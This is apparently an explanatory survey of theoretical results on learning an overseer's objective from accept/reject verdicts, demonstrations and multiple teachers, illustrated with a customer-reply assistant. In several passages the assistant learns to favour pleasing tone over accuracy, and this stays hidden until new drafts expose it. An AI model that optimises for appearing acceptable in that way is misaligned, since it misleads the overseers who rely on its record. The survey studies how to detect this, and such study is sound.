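Here ε is the largest acceptable error, δ is the acceptable risk of exceeding it, and p_c measures how common borderline proposals are. A random proposal must have a probability of at least p_c ε of falling within ε above the threshold, and also at least p_c ε of falling within ε below it.

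If the overseer accepts at least one proposal from the narrow band above c and rejects at least one from the band below, any threshold that fits both verdicts must lie within ε of c. The chance that m random proposals all miss a given band is at most (1 − p_c ε)ᵐ, which is less than exp(−m p_c ε). The formula makes this chance at most δ/2.

If drafts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, p_c is 1, and 106 verdicts are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. If borderline drafts are a tenth as common, the number rises to 1,060. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

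Predicting the overseer's verdicts is much easier than finding c. Suppose 99% of drafts are either almost certainly correct or almost certainly wrong. An assistant that assumes a threshold of 50% will then correctly predict at least 99% of the verdicts of an overseer whose threshold is 80%. High accuracy in predicting verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a system has found the right objective.

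The theorem also requires an overseer who never makes a mistake. If a supervisor with a threshold of 80% misreads one draft and accepts it at 30%, then rejects another at 60%, no threshold fits both verdicts. The assistant could choose the threshold that conflicts with the fewest verdicts, as Angluin and Laird's learner does. But mistakes are likely to be most common near the threshold, as in the Boltzmann model, which is where the assistant most needs the verdicts.

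Laidlaw and Russell discuss two earlier methods for choosing questions, both of which favour questions that people can answer confidently. They argue that borderline cases are probably harder for people to judge, but that a system cannot locate the threshold exactly without verdicts close to it.

### Why clear-cut cases reveal so little

If the overseer always knows whether a proposal is good, q is always 0 or 1. The overseer then accepts every good proposal and rejects every bad one, whatever the value of c between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that for any ε below 1/4 and any method of estimating c, there is some overseer for whom the estimate is off by at least ε at least half the time, however many verdicts the method uses.

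One of their examples is quarantine during an outbreak. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test came back negative, so an observer learns nothing about an official's priorities from that decision. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision may depend on whether the official puts public health or freedom of movement first. Similarly, an observer learns more about how a jury weighs a wrongful conviction against a wrongful acquittal when the evidence is circumstantial than when the defendant's guilt is beyond dispute.

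The missing information matters when the system itself has to act under uncertainty. Suppose a supervisor trains the assistant only on drafts she can check in full, then lets it send replies unsupervised. One reply is 65% likely to be correct. If a wrong acceptance is four times as bad for her as a wrong rejection, the expected loss is 1.4 from sending the reply and 0.65 from withholding it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the expected loss from sending it is only 0.35. Her verdicts during training fit both objectives equally well.

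### Overseers who ignore some of the evidence

So far the overseer has used all the evidence correctly. Laidlaw and Russell also consider an overseer who considers only certain decision rules and picks the best of them for her value of c. For instance, an emergency doctor under pressure may use only blood pressure and heart rate to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

If the system knows the restriction, it can replace q with the probability that the proposal is good given only the evidence she uses. Suppose a draft looks 85% likely to be correct from its text, but only 60% likely given the order history as well. A supervisor whose threshold c is 0.8 and who never opens the order history accepts it. An assistant that thinks she read everything wrongly concludes that c is at most 0.6, while one that knows her habit correctly concludes that c is at most 0.85. The formula for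 the number of verdicts stays the same, but p_c now measures how common borderline cases are from her point of view. The result requires that raising c never turns a rejection into an acceptance, which holds for any overseer who makes the best use of a fixed part of the evidence.

A system that doesn't know which evidence she ignores has to work this out as well. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of verdicts that suffices is then of the order of

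(α/ε + 1/ε²) × (d + ln(1/δ)) / p_c

The number d is the VC dimension of all the rules she might be using, a measure of how many different patterns of verdicts they can produce. Halving ε doubles the number of verdicts needed when the system knows the restriction, but can quadruple it when the system does not. If she uses s of n possible kinds of evidence, the number needed grows in proportion to s but only with the logarithm of n.

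A further condition concerns the overseer's rule and the closest rule that someone relying on different evidence might follow. A small change in c must not make the disagreement between the two jump, and the constant α limits how fast it can grow relative to its starting value. Laidlaw and Russell give an example of what can go wrong without this condition, in which each proposal has two features that are always both positive or both negative. One overseer looks only at the first feature and has c = 0.4, while another looks only at the second and has c = 0.6. Both accept exactly the proposals whose features are positive, so no number of verdicts can tell them apart, although the first minds wrong rejections more and the second minds wrong acceptances more.

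Laidlaw and Russell prove that assuming the overseer's decisions are nearly optimal, without saying how they fall short, is not enough to identify c. Suppose 1% of drafts are spread evenly between 50% and 80%, and the supervisor accepts them all. She is making no mistakes if her c is 0.5, but if it is 0.8, she loses an average of 0.15 on each of those drafts. That is only 0.0015 per draft overall, on a scale where a wrong acceptance loses 0.8, so her decisions are nearly optimal whether c is 0.5 or 0.8.

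### Mistaking beliefs for values

The method also assumes that the system knows what the overseer knew. Suppose the assistant has read the customer's account and puts a draft's chance of being correct at 95%, while the supervisor has seen only the customer's message and puts it at 70%. Her threshold for accepting is 80%, so she rejects the draft. The assistant concludes that her threshold c is above 0.95, which would make a wrong acceptance more than 19 times as bad for her as a wrong rejection, when it is actually four times as bad. The same problem arises on a larger scale when overseers see only part of what happened.

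Even with the same evidence, her probabilities must be right. Suppose an overconfident supervisor squares the true odds that a draft is correct, so when they are 2 to 1, she thinks they are 4 to 1. She considers a wrong acceptance four times as bad as a wrong rejection, so she accepts a draft when she thinks it is at least 80% likely to be correct.

| True chance that the draft is correct | Her estimate | Her verdict |
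|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | reject |
| 60% | 69% | reject |
| 70% | 84% | accept |
| 80% | 94% | accept |

She switches from rejecting to accepting at a true probability of 67%. An assistant that assumes she is well calibrated concludes that she considers a wrong acceptance only twice as bad as a wrong rejection. Further verdicts make it more certain of this wrong answer, because they all fit a threshold of 67%. If the assistant considers only the thresholds 50% and 80%, her rejection at 60% rules out the first and her acceptance at 70% rules out the second, so the assistant can at least tell that something is wrong.

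A one-sided bias may give no such warning. Suppose fluent writing leads her to give a draft an 80% chance of being good when the real chance is 50%. If she minds wrong acceptances four times as much as wrong rejections, she will accept the same drafts as a well-calibrated supervisor who minds both equally. The assistant will then wrongly infer that she minds both mistakes equally, and none of her verdicts will contradict that.

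The verdicts identify the true probability at which she changes her mind, which depends on both her beliefs and her values. Any switching point is compatible with any value of c if her estimates are distorted in the right way. Laidlaw and Russell propose using their method to test decision-makers for unfairness by estimating c separately for different groups, and the same ambiguity affects this test. Suppose a doctor treats insured patients when their chance of a heart attack reaches 20%, but uninsured patients only when it reaches 30%. She appears to care less about missing heart attacks in the uninsured, but she may weigh the mistakes equally in both groups and underestimate the risk for uninsured patients, taking a 30% chance for 20%. Better information would help if she misjudges the risk, but not if her values differ between the groups.

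Separating the two requires data other than verdicts. The supervisor could write down how likely she thinks each draft is to be correct, and the company could later check how many were. If two thirds of the drafts she rated at 80% turn out to be correct, the assistant can convert the 67% it observed back into her real threshold of 80%. Another approach is to tell her the probabilities and ask what she would do, much as economists measure attitudes to risk by offering people lotteries. Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may answer such questions inaccurately because abstract choices can be hard to evaluate, and they see avoiding this problem as an advantage of observing real decisions.

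They acknowledge that a system rarely knows the true probabilities in practice, though it could estimate them from data. They also assume that people minimise expected cost, which conflicts with prospect theory, a leading account of how people handle risk. The assistant would mistake a supervisor who gives too much weight to a small chance of disaster for one who thinks the disaster is worse.

### Overseers who are still learning

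An overseer's probabilities may also improve with practice. A new supervisor might accept long apologies until she notices that customers complain about them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer while someone is still learning. In their model, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees its reward, while a predictor sees only the actions. Their example is a film recommender whose user tries several genres before finding out that he likes thrillers. The supervisor's actions are accepting and rejecting, and each kind of draft is a separate *state*, or situation in which she has to choose.

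The weaker of their two assumptions limits the learner's *regret*, which is the total reward she would have earned by always taking the best action, minus what she earned. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so her average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If her regret is at most √T, for example, her average regret is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

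This is enough to find out which action she prefers. The predictor guesses that the best action is the one she took last time. Its losses then repeat hers one round later, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds her regret by at most 1. When there are several states, the predictor stores her last action in each, and the excess is at most the number of states.

For a single kind of draft, the predictor can also choose the action it guessed most often as its final answer. If there are two actions and regret is at most √T after every round T, then after 10,000 rounds that action is at most about 0.02 worse than the best one. The supervisor's early mistakes therefore do little harm in the long run.

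Low regret does not show how much better the preferred action is. Suppose the supervisor accepts every short apology from the first day. She has no regret if accepting is worth 1 and rejecting is worth 0. She also has none if both are worth 1/2 and she accepts out of habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no predictor can guarantee that its average error in estimating the rewards shrinks to zero. Under at least one of these two pairs of rewards, the error averages 0.35 or more per round, measured as the straight-line distance between the true and predicted pairs. An assistant therefore could not use her verdicts to work out how much a short apology is worth to her compared with some other benefit.

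To recover the sizes of the rewards, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume instead that the learner follows the Boltzmann model and that her estimates of the rewards approach the true ones over time. They write β for 1/ω, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. The predictor counts how often she takes each action and infers the rewards from the counts. With two actions and β = 1, the difference between the two rewards is the logarithm of the ratio of the counts, so a supervisor who accepts a kind of draft 95% of the time values accepting it about 3 units more than rejecting it.

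Verdicts from the learning period distort this estimate at first. Suppose she accepts half of the first 100 drafts, while she is still unsure, and 95% afterwards. After 200 drafts, the overall acceptance rate is 72.5%, and the predictor estimates the difference as 0.97 instead of 2.94. After 10,000 drafts, the estimate is 2.85.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the total error in the overseer's own estimates grows no faster than √T, the predictor's average error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. The guarantee holds only once she has tried every action, and the error bound grows in inverse proportion to how often she takes the rarest one. If she rejects a kind of draft once in a hundred times, the bound is about 50 times looser than if she rejects it half the time. The predictor must also be given β, and it can recover only the differences between rewards,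 because adding the same amount to every reward leaves her choices unchanged.

The extra information comes from the learner's continuing mistakes. A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β keeps taking the worse action at a steady rate even after she has learned the true rewards, so she is not a no-regret learner unless the actions are equally good. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not capture people's limited rationality, because a perfect Boltzmann learner would need to estimate the rewards perfectly.

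Both assumptions also rule out a supervisor who stops learning too early. If she rejects every informal reply from the start, she never sees how customers respond to them. She may keep rejecting them for years, even though she would prefer them if she tried a few. The predictor that copies her last verdict will record rejection as her preference.

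## Finding an acceptable answer without identifying the objective

Picking an acceptable answer can be easier than identifying the intended objective. Hanneke and colleagues ask when a system can learn to pick an acceptable answer if it knows only that the overseer's objective is on a given list, which may be infinite.

In this model, a *reference policy* writes the answers, such as a language model not yet trained on people's preferences. For almost every prompt, each answer it writes is acceptable with probability at least γ. During training, the system receives m prompts, each with a slate of k independently written answers, and the overseer accepts or rejects every answer. The system then receives new prompts with new slates and has to choose one answer from each slate without verdicts.

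A list of candidates is *alignment learnable* if, for any ε and δ above 0, finite k and m are enough for the system to choose acceptably on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new slates, with probability at least 1 − δ. This must hold whichever candidate is the intended objective, and for every mix of prompts and every reference policy that satisfies the condition on γ.

The system is bound to fail if no answer on the slate is acceptable. The probability of this is at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, which is less than exp(−γk), so it is below ε when

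k ≥ (1/γ) ln(1/ε)

With ε = 0.01, a slate needs 24 answers if γ = 0.2 and 231 if γ = 0.02. The system can also choose an unacceptable answer from a slate that contains an acceptable one, so the full theorem's bound allows ε/2 for each kind of failure. This raises the slate size for γ = 0.2 from 24 to 27.

### The alignment dimension

The number of training slates depends on how many independent choices between answers the list leaves open. Take d pairs of answers, where each pair responds to one prompt, and name one answer in each pair the winner. The list *shatters* these pairs if, for each of the 2ᵈ ways to name the winners, some candidate accepts every winner and rejects every loser. The *alignment dimension* is the largest d for which the list shatters some set of d pairs.

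In the running example, A (accuracy) and B (pleasing the customer) together shatter one pair of replies, one long, accurate and displeasing, the other long, inaccurate and pleasing. Adding C (brevity) does not raise the dimension to 2, because shattering two pairs requires all four combinations of winners, and three candidates can produce at most three.

Four candidate objectives can shatter two pairs of replies. Suppose the supervisor applies either A or B to refund requests, and either A or B to complaints. For each kind of message, the assistant has one reply that is accurate but displeasing and one that is pleasing but inaccurate.

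| Objective for refunds | Objective for complaints | Winner for the refund request | Winner for the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | accurate | accurate |
| A | B | accurate | pleasing |
| B | A | pleasing | accurate |
| B | B | pleasing | pleasing |

Each candidate produces at most one set of winners, so N candidates can shatter d pairs only if 2ᵈ ≤ N. The alignment dimension is therefore at most log₂ N, or 10 for a list of 1,024 candidates. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a list is alignment learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite, so every finite list is alignment learnable.

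An infinite list of possible objectives may not be learnable. If the supervisor could choose between A and B separately for each of an unlimited number of customers, the dimension would be infinite, and verdicts about one customer would give no information about the next. The general proof uses the same idea. The training slates contain mk answers, so they give information about at most mk pairs. If the list shatters at least 4mk² pairs, the prompts and reference policy can be chosen so that, with probability at least 3/4, a new slate contains only answers from pairs on which the system has no information. If the intended objective is equally likely to favour either answer in each pair, the system's choice from such a slate is no better than a coin toss, so its average failure rate is at least 3/8.

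### Choosing by tournament

The method that proves the other half of the theorem trains a *comparator* to predict which of two answers to a prompt the overseer would accept. The method does not estimate the objective. It draws two answers at random from each training slate and trains the comparator on the pair only if the overseer accepted one and rejected the other. The alignment dimension is the VC dimension of these comparisons, and an existing theorem shows that a finite VC dimension is enough to learn them.

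The comparator compares every pair of answers in a new slate and gives a point to the one it ranks higher. The system picks the answer with the most points. Suppose two answers are acceptable and three are not, and the comparator ranks the acceptable answer higher in every pair that contains one of each. Each acceptable answer beats all three unacceptable ones, so it scores at least 3. An unacceptable answer loses to both acceptable ones and can beat at most two others, so it scores at most 2. The winner is therefore acceptable, however the comparator ranks two acceptable answers or two unacceptable ones.

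The comparator has to be very accurate, however. A slate of 27 answers contains 351 pairs, and the theorem keeps the probability of an error on any of them below 0.5% by allowing an error on only about one random pair in 70,000. The number of training slates that suffices is of the order of

(k²/ε) × (d + ln(1/δ))

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 27 answers and ε = 0.01, the first factor alone is 72,900. Hanneke and colleagues leave the smallest sufficient number as an open question. They also leave open which lists are learnable when the overseer judges only one answer per prompt, but conjecture that the alignment dimension decides this too.

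### Why estimating the objective first can fail

A more obvious approach is to estimate the objective from the verdicts and choose the answer with the highest estimated score. Hanneke and colleagues give examples where this fails but a simple rule succeeds.

Suppose the assistant has two drafts for each customer, a plain one and one with a joke. Every candidate accepts the plain draft for every customer. The candidates accept the joke draft for different sets of customers, and the list includes a candidate for every possible set. The alignment dimension is 0, because no candidate rejects a plain draft. Without any training, the assistant can send the plain draft whenever it is on the slate. If the slate has only the joke draft, the assistant can send that, because it must be acceptable if the slate contains an acceptable answer.

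An assistant that first looks for a candidate fitting the verdicts may do much worse. Suppose the supervisor dislikes all jokes. Her verdicts on past customers also fit a candidate that accepts the joke for every new customer. This candidate gives both drafts the same score, so the assistant may send a joke every time.

In another example, the answers have an order. Drafts offer discounts of different sizes, and the supervisor accepts any discount up to a limit that varies unpredictably between customers. If slates contain the largest acceptable discount and the next one up, an accept-or-reject rule learned from other customers does little better than chance. The smallest discount on the slate is still acceptable whenever any discount on it is. A graded score that ranked smaller discounts higher would also work here, and Hanneke and colleagues do not rule out that learning such scores is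 enough in general.

Choosing the draft with the smallest discount is a cautious strategy, because every candidate that accepts anything on the slate accepts that draft. But sometimes the candidates have no acceptable draft in common. In the joke example, suppose that for one unknown customer, the joke is always acceptable and the plain draft may not be. For each new customer, some candidates accept only the plain draft and others only the joke, so the cautious strategy doesn't determine which draft to send. Always sending the plain draft would still be wrong for at most one customer.

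### When new drafts separate A and B

A system can meet the guarantee even if no verdict shows which objective the overseer holds. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's drafts are both accurate and pleasing, and the rest are neither. A and B imply the same verdict on every draft, so the assistant can learn to choose well by checking facts or by recognising a pleasant tone. With 27 drafts per slate, either method can succeed more than 99% of the time.

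The company then switches to a new language model. Now 20% of drafts are accurate but displeasing, 20% are pleasing but inaccurate, and 60% are neither. If the supervisor holds A, each draft still has a 20% chance of being acceptable, so γ has not changed. But an assistant that chooses by tone will pick a pleasing, inaccurate draft on the 99.8% of slates that contain one, so its success rate falls from over 99% to below 1%.

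This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees success only when new prompts and answers come from the same source as the training data. Training on slates from the new model would quickly distinguish A from B. Until then, the assistant's good record cannot reveal the problem, because an assistant that checked facts would have had the same record.

The drafts that separate A and B do not have to be absent during training. If they determine the right choice on 0.5% of slates, an assistant that gets all of these wrong can still meet a 1% error target. It will fail far more often if such drafts become common.

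### Learning from correct answers alone

Overseers can also teach a system by showing it good answers. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, consider a system that sees one correct answer to each question but never learns whether its own answers were right. A record of only accepted drafts provides the same kind of information.

Developers usually train language models on such examples by maximum likelihood, which makes the examples as probable as possible under the model. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail even with only two candidates. Suppose one accepts only accurate replies and the other accepts every reply. If the supervisor uses the first, all her examples are accurate, but they fit the second just as well. A maximum-likelihood learner that may use any policy allowed by either candidate will copy her answers to familiar questions,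 but on a new question it may follow the second candidate and give an inaccurate answer. One rejection of an inaccurate reply would rule out the second candidate, but the examples contain no rejections.

Their own algorithm starts by giving every candidate a weight of 1. It answers each question with the reply accepted by the candidates with the largest total weight. In this example, an accurate reply has a total weight of 2 and an inaccurate one has 1, so the algorithm gives the accurate reply. After receiving the overseer's answer, it eliminates every candidate that rejects that answer. It then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that would have rejected the algorithm's own answer, without information on whether that answer was wrong.

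This doubling limits the number of mistakes. The algorithm's answer had at least as much support as the overseer's, so elimination removes at least as much weight as doubling adds. The total therefore never rises above its starting value, N. The weight of the intended objective doubles with every mistake, reaching 2ᴹ after M mistakes. Since 2ᴹ cannot exceed N, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For 1,024 candidates, the limit is 10, while a majority vote that eliminates candidates but never doubles weights can make 511 mistakes on some lists of that size.

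For m random questions with correct answers, Joshi and colleagues prove that a version of this algorithm fails on at most a fraction

(16 ln N + 12 ln(2/δ)) / m

of new questions, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,024 candidates, about 17,500 examples are enough for a 1% failure rate at 99% confidence. The algorithm writes its own answers instead of choosing from a slate, which means it has to find the best-supported answer among all possible ones. The theorem takes for granted that it can do so.

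The guarantee holds simultaneously for every candidate objective that fits all the examples. If every example is both accurate and pleasing, the system learns to give answers that are both, whichever the supervisor wants. But if a new kind of question has no answer that is both, the examples contain no information about which objective should take priority.

If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the system can only aim to do about as well as the demonstrator, and in the worst case the number of examples needed to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, explain the difference with a single question with two possible answers, one of them correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of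 that, the system has to find out which answer is correct, which takes thousands of examples. If it may give two answers and the better one counts, it can give both and needs no examples.

More generally, they prove that a system that may return two or more answers needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is. With 1,024 candidates and two answers, about 4,500 examples are enough to come within one percentage point of the demonstrator at 99% confidence. An assistant unsure between A and B could similarly offer one accurate reply and one pleasing reply. But the supervisor would then have to choose between them, whereas in Hanneke and colleagues' model the system must choose.

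### Wrong verdicts and missing candidates

Hanneke and colleagues assume that the list contains the intended objective and that no verdict is wrong. They call their work an initial step and prove nothing about noisy verdicts or incomplete lists.

Random errors would leave much of the information in the comparisons intact. Suppose the supervisor misjudges each answer independently with probability 0.2. When one answer in a pair is acceptable and the other is not, her two verdicts put them in the right order 64% of the time and in the wrong order 4% of the time. Otherwise she gives both the same verdict, and the system discards the pair. Among the pairs it keeps, the right order is therefore 16 times as common as the wrong one. But her errors also give some equally good answers different verdicts, so there may be no candidate that fits all the comparisons. The learner in the proof works only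 if there is such a candidate, so the system would need a learner that tolerates errors, as well as more slates.

An incomplete list of candidate objectives can be a more serious problem. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026) study a system that answers one question per round, where several answers may be correct. They compare three kinds of feedback: one correct answer, one correct answer plus a verdict on the system's own answer, and the full set of correct answers. If a list of N candidates contains the intended objective, the best method makes at most log₂ N mistakes with any of the three kinds of feedback.

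If the list of candidates may be incomplete, Pour and colleagues compare the system with the best candidate on it. The system's regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number of rounds in which that candidate fails to match the set of correct answers exactly. In their example, there is one question with three possible answers, and each of three candidates accepts a different pair of answers. If the system receives only one correct answer per round, every method has an expected regret of at least T/9 on some sequence of T rounds, or about 111 after 1,000 rounds. If it receives the full set of correct answers each round, it can keep its expected regret below 1.6 for any number of rounds.

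A verdict on the system's own answer is enough to avoid the first of these outcomes, because total regret then grows no faster than √(T log T) and average regret per round shrinks to zero. In the bad case, the correct answers that the system sees are random and don't show whether its preferred answer is also correct, but a verdict does.

Pour and colleagues do not analyse feedback that is only a verdict, because they consider it very weak. Each rejection may rule out only one possibility, as when each candidate has one acceptable reply. Hanneke and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the reference policy already gives an acceptable answer with probability γ.

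### Testing on requirements held back from training

The assistant that chose replies by tone met its supervisor's standard on familiar drafts but not on new ones. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) propose looking for such failures by dividing the overseers' intention into many requirements, training the system on some and testing it on others. Their framework, *Aligned-PAC*, is named after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of how well success on random examples carries over to new ones.

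Each requirement specifies a range of situations, a way to score failures from 0 to 1, and the highest acceptable average score. For example, at most 2% of replies to refund requests may contain a factual error, and at most 10% of replies to complaints may be rude. A probability distribution over requirements represents the overseer's whole intention, and the system should minimise the probability of violating a requirement drawn from that distribution. Once the assistant is polite enough, more politeness does not lower this probability and cannot make up for factual errors.

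Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate this with a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. A car that copies ordinary steering slightly better can get a better average score even if it reacts worse to rare hazards. A separate requirement for hazards would reveal the problem.

Their simplest test draws requirements at random and approves the system only if it passes all of them. To find out whether the system violates more than a fraction ε of requirements by more than a margin s, it uses

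2 ln(1/δ)/ε requirements, with ln 2/(2s²) situations for each

With ε = δ = 0.05 and s = 0.1, this comes to 120 requirements with 35 situations each, or 4,200 situations. A system that violates more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of approval. A good system may also fail, because a system exactly at the limit for some requirement will often exceed it by chance.

A second test estimates the *mis-alignment gap*. For each requirement, it squares the amount by which the system exceeds the limit, or counts 0 if the system stays within the limit. The gap is the average of these values over all requirements minus their average over the requirements used in training. A small gap is reassuring only if the system also does well on the training requirements, since the gap could also be small because the system does equally badly on both.

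The simplest method needs 3,506 fresh requirements and about 70,000 situations to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a method that tries most requirements on a few situations and a few requirements on many. The number of situations then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The number of fresh requirements must also grow with 1/ε². If developers use the result to change the system, they need either fresh requirements to test it again or an analysis that accounts for the change.

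The paper also proposes a training method called *proxy-boosting*. Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of requirements and then gives more weight to those the model violates. The final system picks one of these models at random for each task. If one model could meet every requirement with some slack, and training reliably finds a model almost as good for each mixture, the final system meets every training requirement on average. For 100 requirements, a slack of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, and 95% confidence, this guarantee requires about 24,000 rounds of training. The guarantee covers only the training requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's main open question is how many training requirements a system needs before its success extends to others.

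These results account for chance in which situations the test draws, but they assume the verdicts are correct. Suppose the supervisor checks replies to refund requests and misjudges 5% of them at random. Even a perfect assistant will appear to get 5% of its replies wrong and fail the 2% requirement. If the company knows her error rate, it can use Angluin and Laird's formula to raise the limit to 6.8%. It cannot correct the limit this way if she tends to overlook errors in pleasing replies, because her error rate then depends on which replies the assistant sends.

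A test on new requirements may miss the assistant that relies on tone. If 1% of requirements concern drafts that are pleasing but inaccurate, a random sample of 120 has a 30% chance of containing none of them. If no requirement concerns such drafts, the assistant will pass every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that their guarantees depend on the chosen distribution, and that many near-duplicate requirements may still leave out something important. They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and search for missing ones, although developers would have to find a way to avoid blind spots the agent shares with the system it tests.

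## Several overseers who differ in reliability or in objective

A company that needs thousands of verdicts must collect them from many people. These overseers may want the same thing but make mistakes at different rates, or they may want different things. Training methods often ignore both possibilities. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) cites three well-known projects that trained language models as if all feedback came from one overseer, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

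### Weighing overseers by their reliability

Suppose all the supervisors hold the same objective, which is either A (accuracy) or B (pleasing the customer). A senior supervisor errs 5% of the time, and three trainees each err 40% of the time. The senior supervisor accepts a long, accurate, displeasing reply, and all three trainees reject it. The senior supervisor's verdict multiplies the odds of A by 19, and each trainee's verdict divides them by 1.5, so the four verdicts together favor A by 5.6 to 1, although a majority vote would pick B. Yamagata and colleagues combine trainers' labels this way, which is correct if the trainers' errors are independent.

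If the assistant doesn't know the error rates, it can estimate them from how often the supervisors agree. If two supervisors err independently at rates η₁ and η₂, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is (1 − 2η₁)(1 − 2η₂). Suppose the first and second supervisors agree on 74% of drafts, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2η₁)² = 0.64, so the first supervisor errs 10% of the time. The other two err 20% and 30% of the time.

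Error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement, so the assistant also needs a reason to believe that the supervisors are usually right. In Yamagata and colleagues' method, the game score provides it. They tested the method in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, whose accuracy ranged from 20% to 90% and who commented on a fifth of the moves. The estimates of the trainers' accuracy converged to the true values, even for trainers who were usually wrong. The agent also scored higher than one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time.

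### Choosing whom to ask

Reliable overseers tend to be expensive. Freedman and colleagues use a model called the *Hidden Utility Bandit* to study how a system should choose among overseers and when it should stop asking. The model extends a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payouts. In the new version, pulling an arm produces an item, such as an apple or a banana. The system sees the item and receives its value, but never observes the value itself. To learn about values, it has to give up a turn and pay a fee to ask a teacher which of two randomly chosen items is better, so the answers are comparisons, not verdicts on single proposals.

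All the teachers follow the Boltzmann model and share one utility function, which assigns each item its value. Each teacher m has a fee fₘ and a rationality βₘ, with a higher βₘ meaning fewer mistakes. The system is given these numbers, but not the utilities or how often each arm produces each item. It tries to maximise its total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

The main example is a program that recommends conferences to a PhD student. The items are three types of paper, the arms are three conferences, and the teachers are three professors with rationalities of 0, 0.01 and 50. The first professor answers at random. If one type of paper is worth 8 and another 2, the second professor picks the better one 51.5% of the time, and the third is practically never wrong.

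*Active Teacher Selection*, or ATS, keeps a probability for each possible combination of utilities and arm contents. Before each step, it simulates the possible results of each available action and picks the action with the highest estimated total reward. It therefore queries a teacher only if the answer could improve later choices by enough to make up for the reward lost by querying.

Freedman and colleagues compared ATS with simpler algorithms on 20 such tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps each. For the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, the "naive" algorithms chose at random whether to recommend a conference or ask a professor. After that, they always recommended the conference that looked best. ATS earned the highest average reward and estimated the utilities most accurately. ATS and the naive algorithms all recommended the best conference about twice as often as an algorithm that recommended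 at random. However, the naive algorithms were at a disadvantage because they could ask only the second professor, whose answers are barely better than a coin toss.

A fairer test of choosing between teachers compares ATS with a version that decides when to ask but asks a randomly chosen professor. That version earned less reward than ATS and typically failed to identify the best conference.

In a second application, the teachers were COVID-19 tests and the arms were two vaccines and no vaccine. Freedman and colleagues put the cost of a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62. ATS found the most effective vaccine with few tests, while the naive algorithms found it but tested too much. An algorithm that treated patients at random and never tested earned slightly more than ATS because it had no testing costs, but it never learned which vaccine was best. Whether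 ATS did better therefore depends on the value of knowing the best vaccine after the trial, which the reward did not include.

The model assumes that the system knows each teacher's rationality, β, but Freedman and colleagues also show how to estimate it by giving every teacher the same pair of items. Suppose one supervisor picks the better of two drafts 90% of the time and another picks it 70% of the time. Their log-odds are 2.20 and 0.85, so the first supervisor's β is 2.6 times the second's. The absolute values remain unknown unless the system knows how much the drafts differ in value. Freedman and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of questions needed, but the limit as written falls when the required confidence rises, so it cannot serve as a guarantee.

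### When the less reliable teacher is more informative

A teacher who makes some mistakes can be more useful to ask than one who makes none. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a perfectly rational teacher reveals which of two items is better, but not by how much. Boltzmann mistakes become rarer as the gap between the items grows, so their frequency indicates the size of the gap.

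The table compares three teachers on two questions about items i and j. In the first, the system is given that the items are 3 units apart and must infer which is better. In the second, it is given that i is better and must infer whether the gap is 1 or 3.

| Teacher's β | Odds that i is better after she picks i | Chance that she picks i if the gap is 1 | Chance that she picks i if the gap is 3 |
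|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over a trillion to 1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 to 1 | 52% | 57% |

The most rational teacher answers the first question immediately but is useless for the second. The teacher of intermediate rationality helps most with the second, because a single mistake by her multiplies the odds of the smaller gap by almost 6. The least rational teacher reveals little about either question.

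Barnett and colleagues tested a method that picks the teacher whose next answer should reduce the system's error most. The system learned how much a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options mattered to users from 21 simulated teachers, whose rationality (β) ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, this method did better than always asking the most rational teacher. It first picked highly rational teachers, whose answers showed which features people liked, and then less rational ones, whose answers showed how much people liked them.

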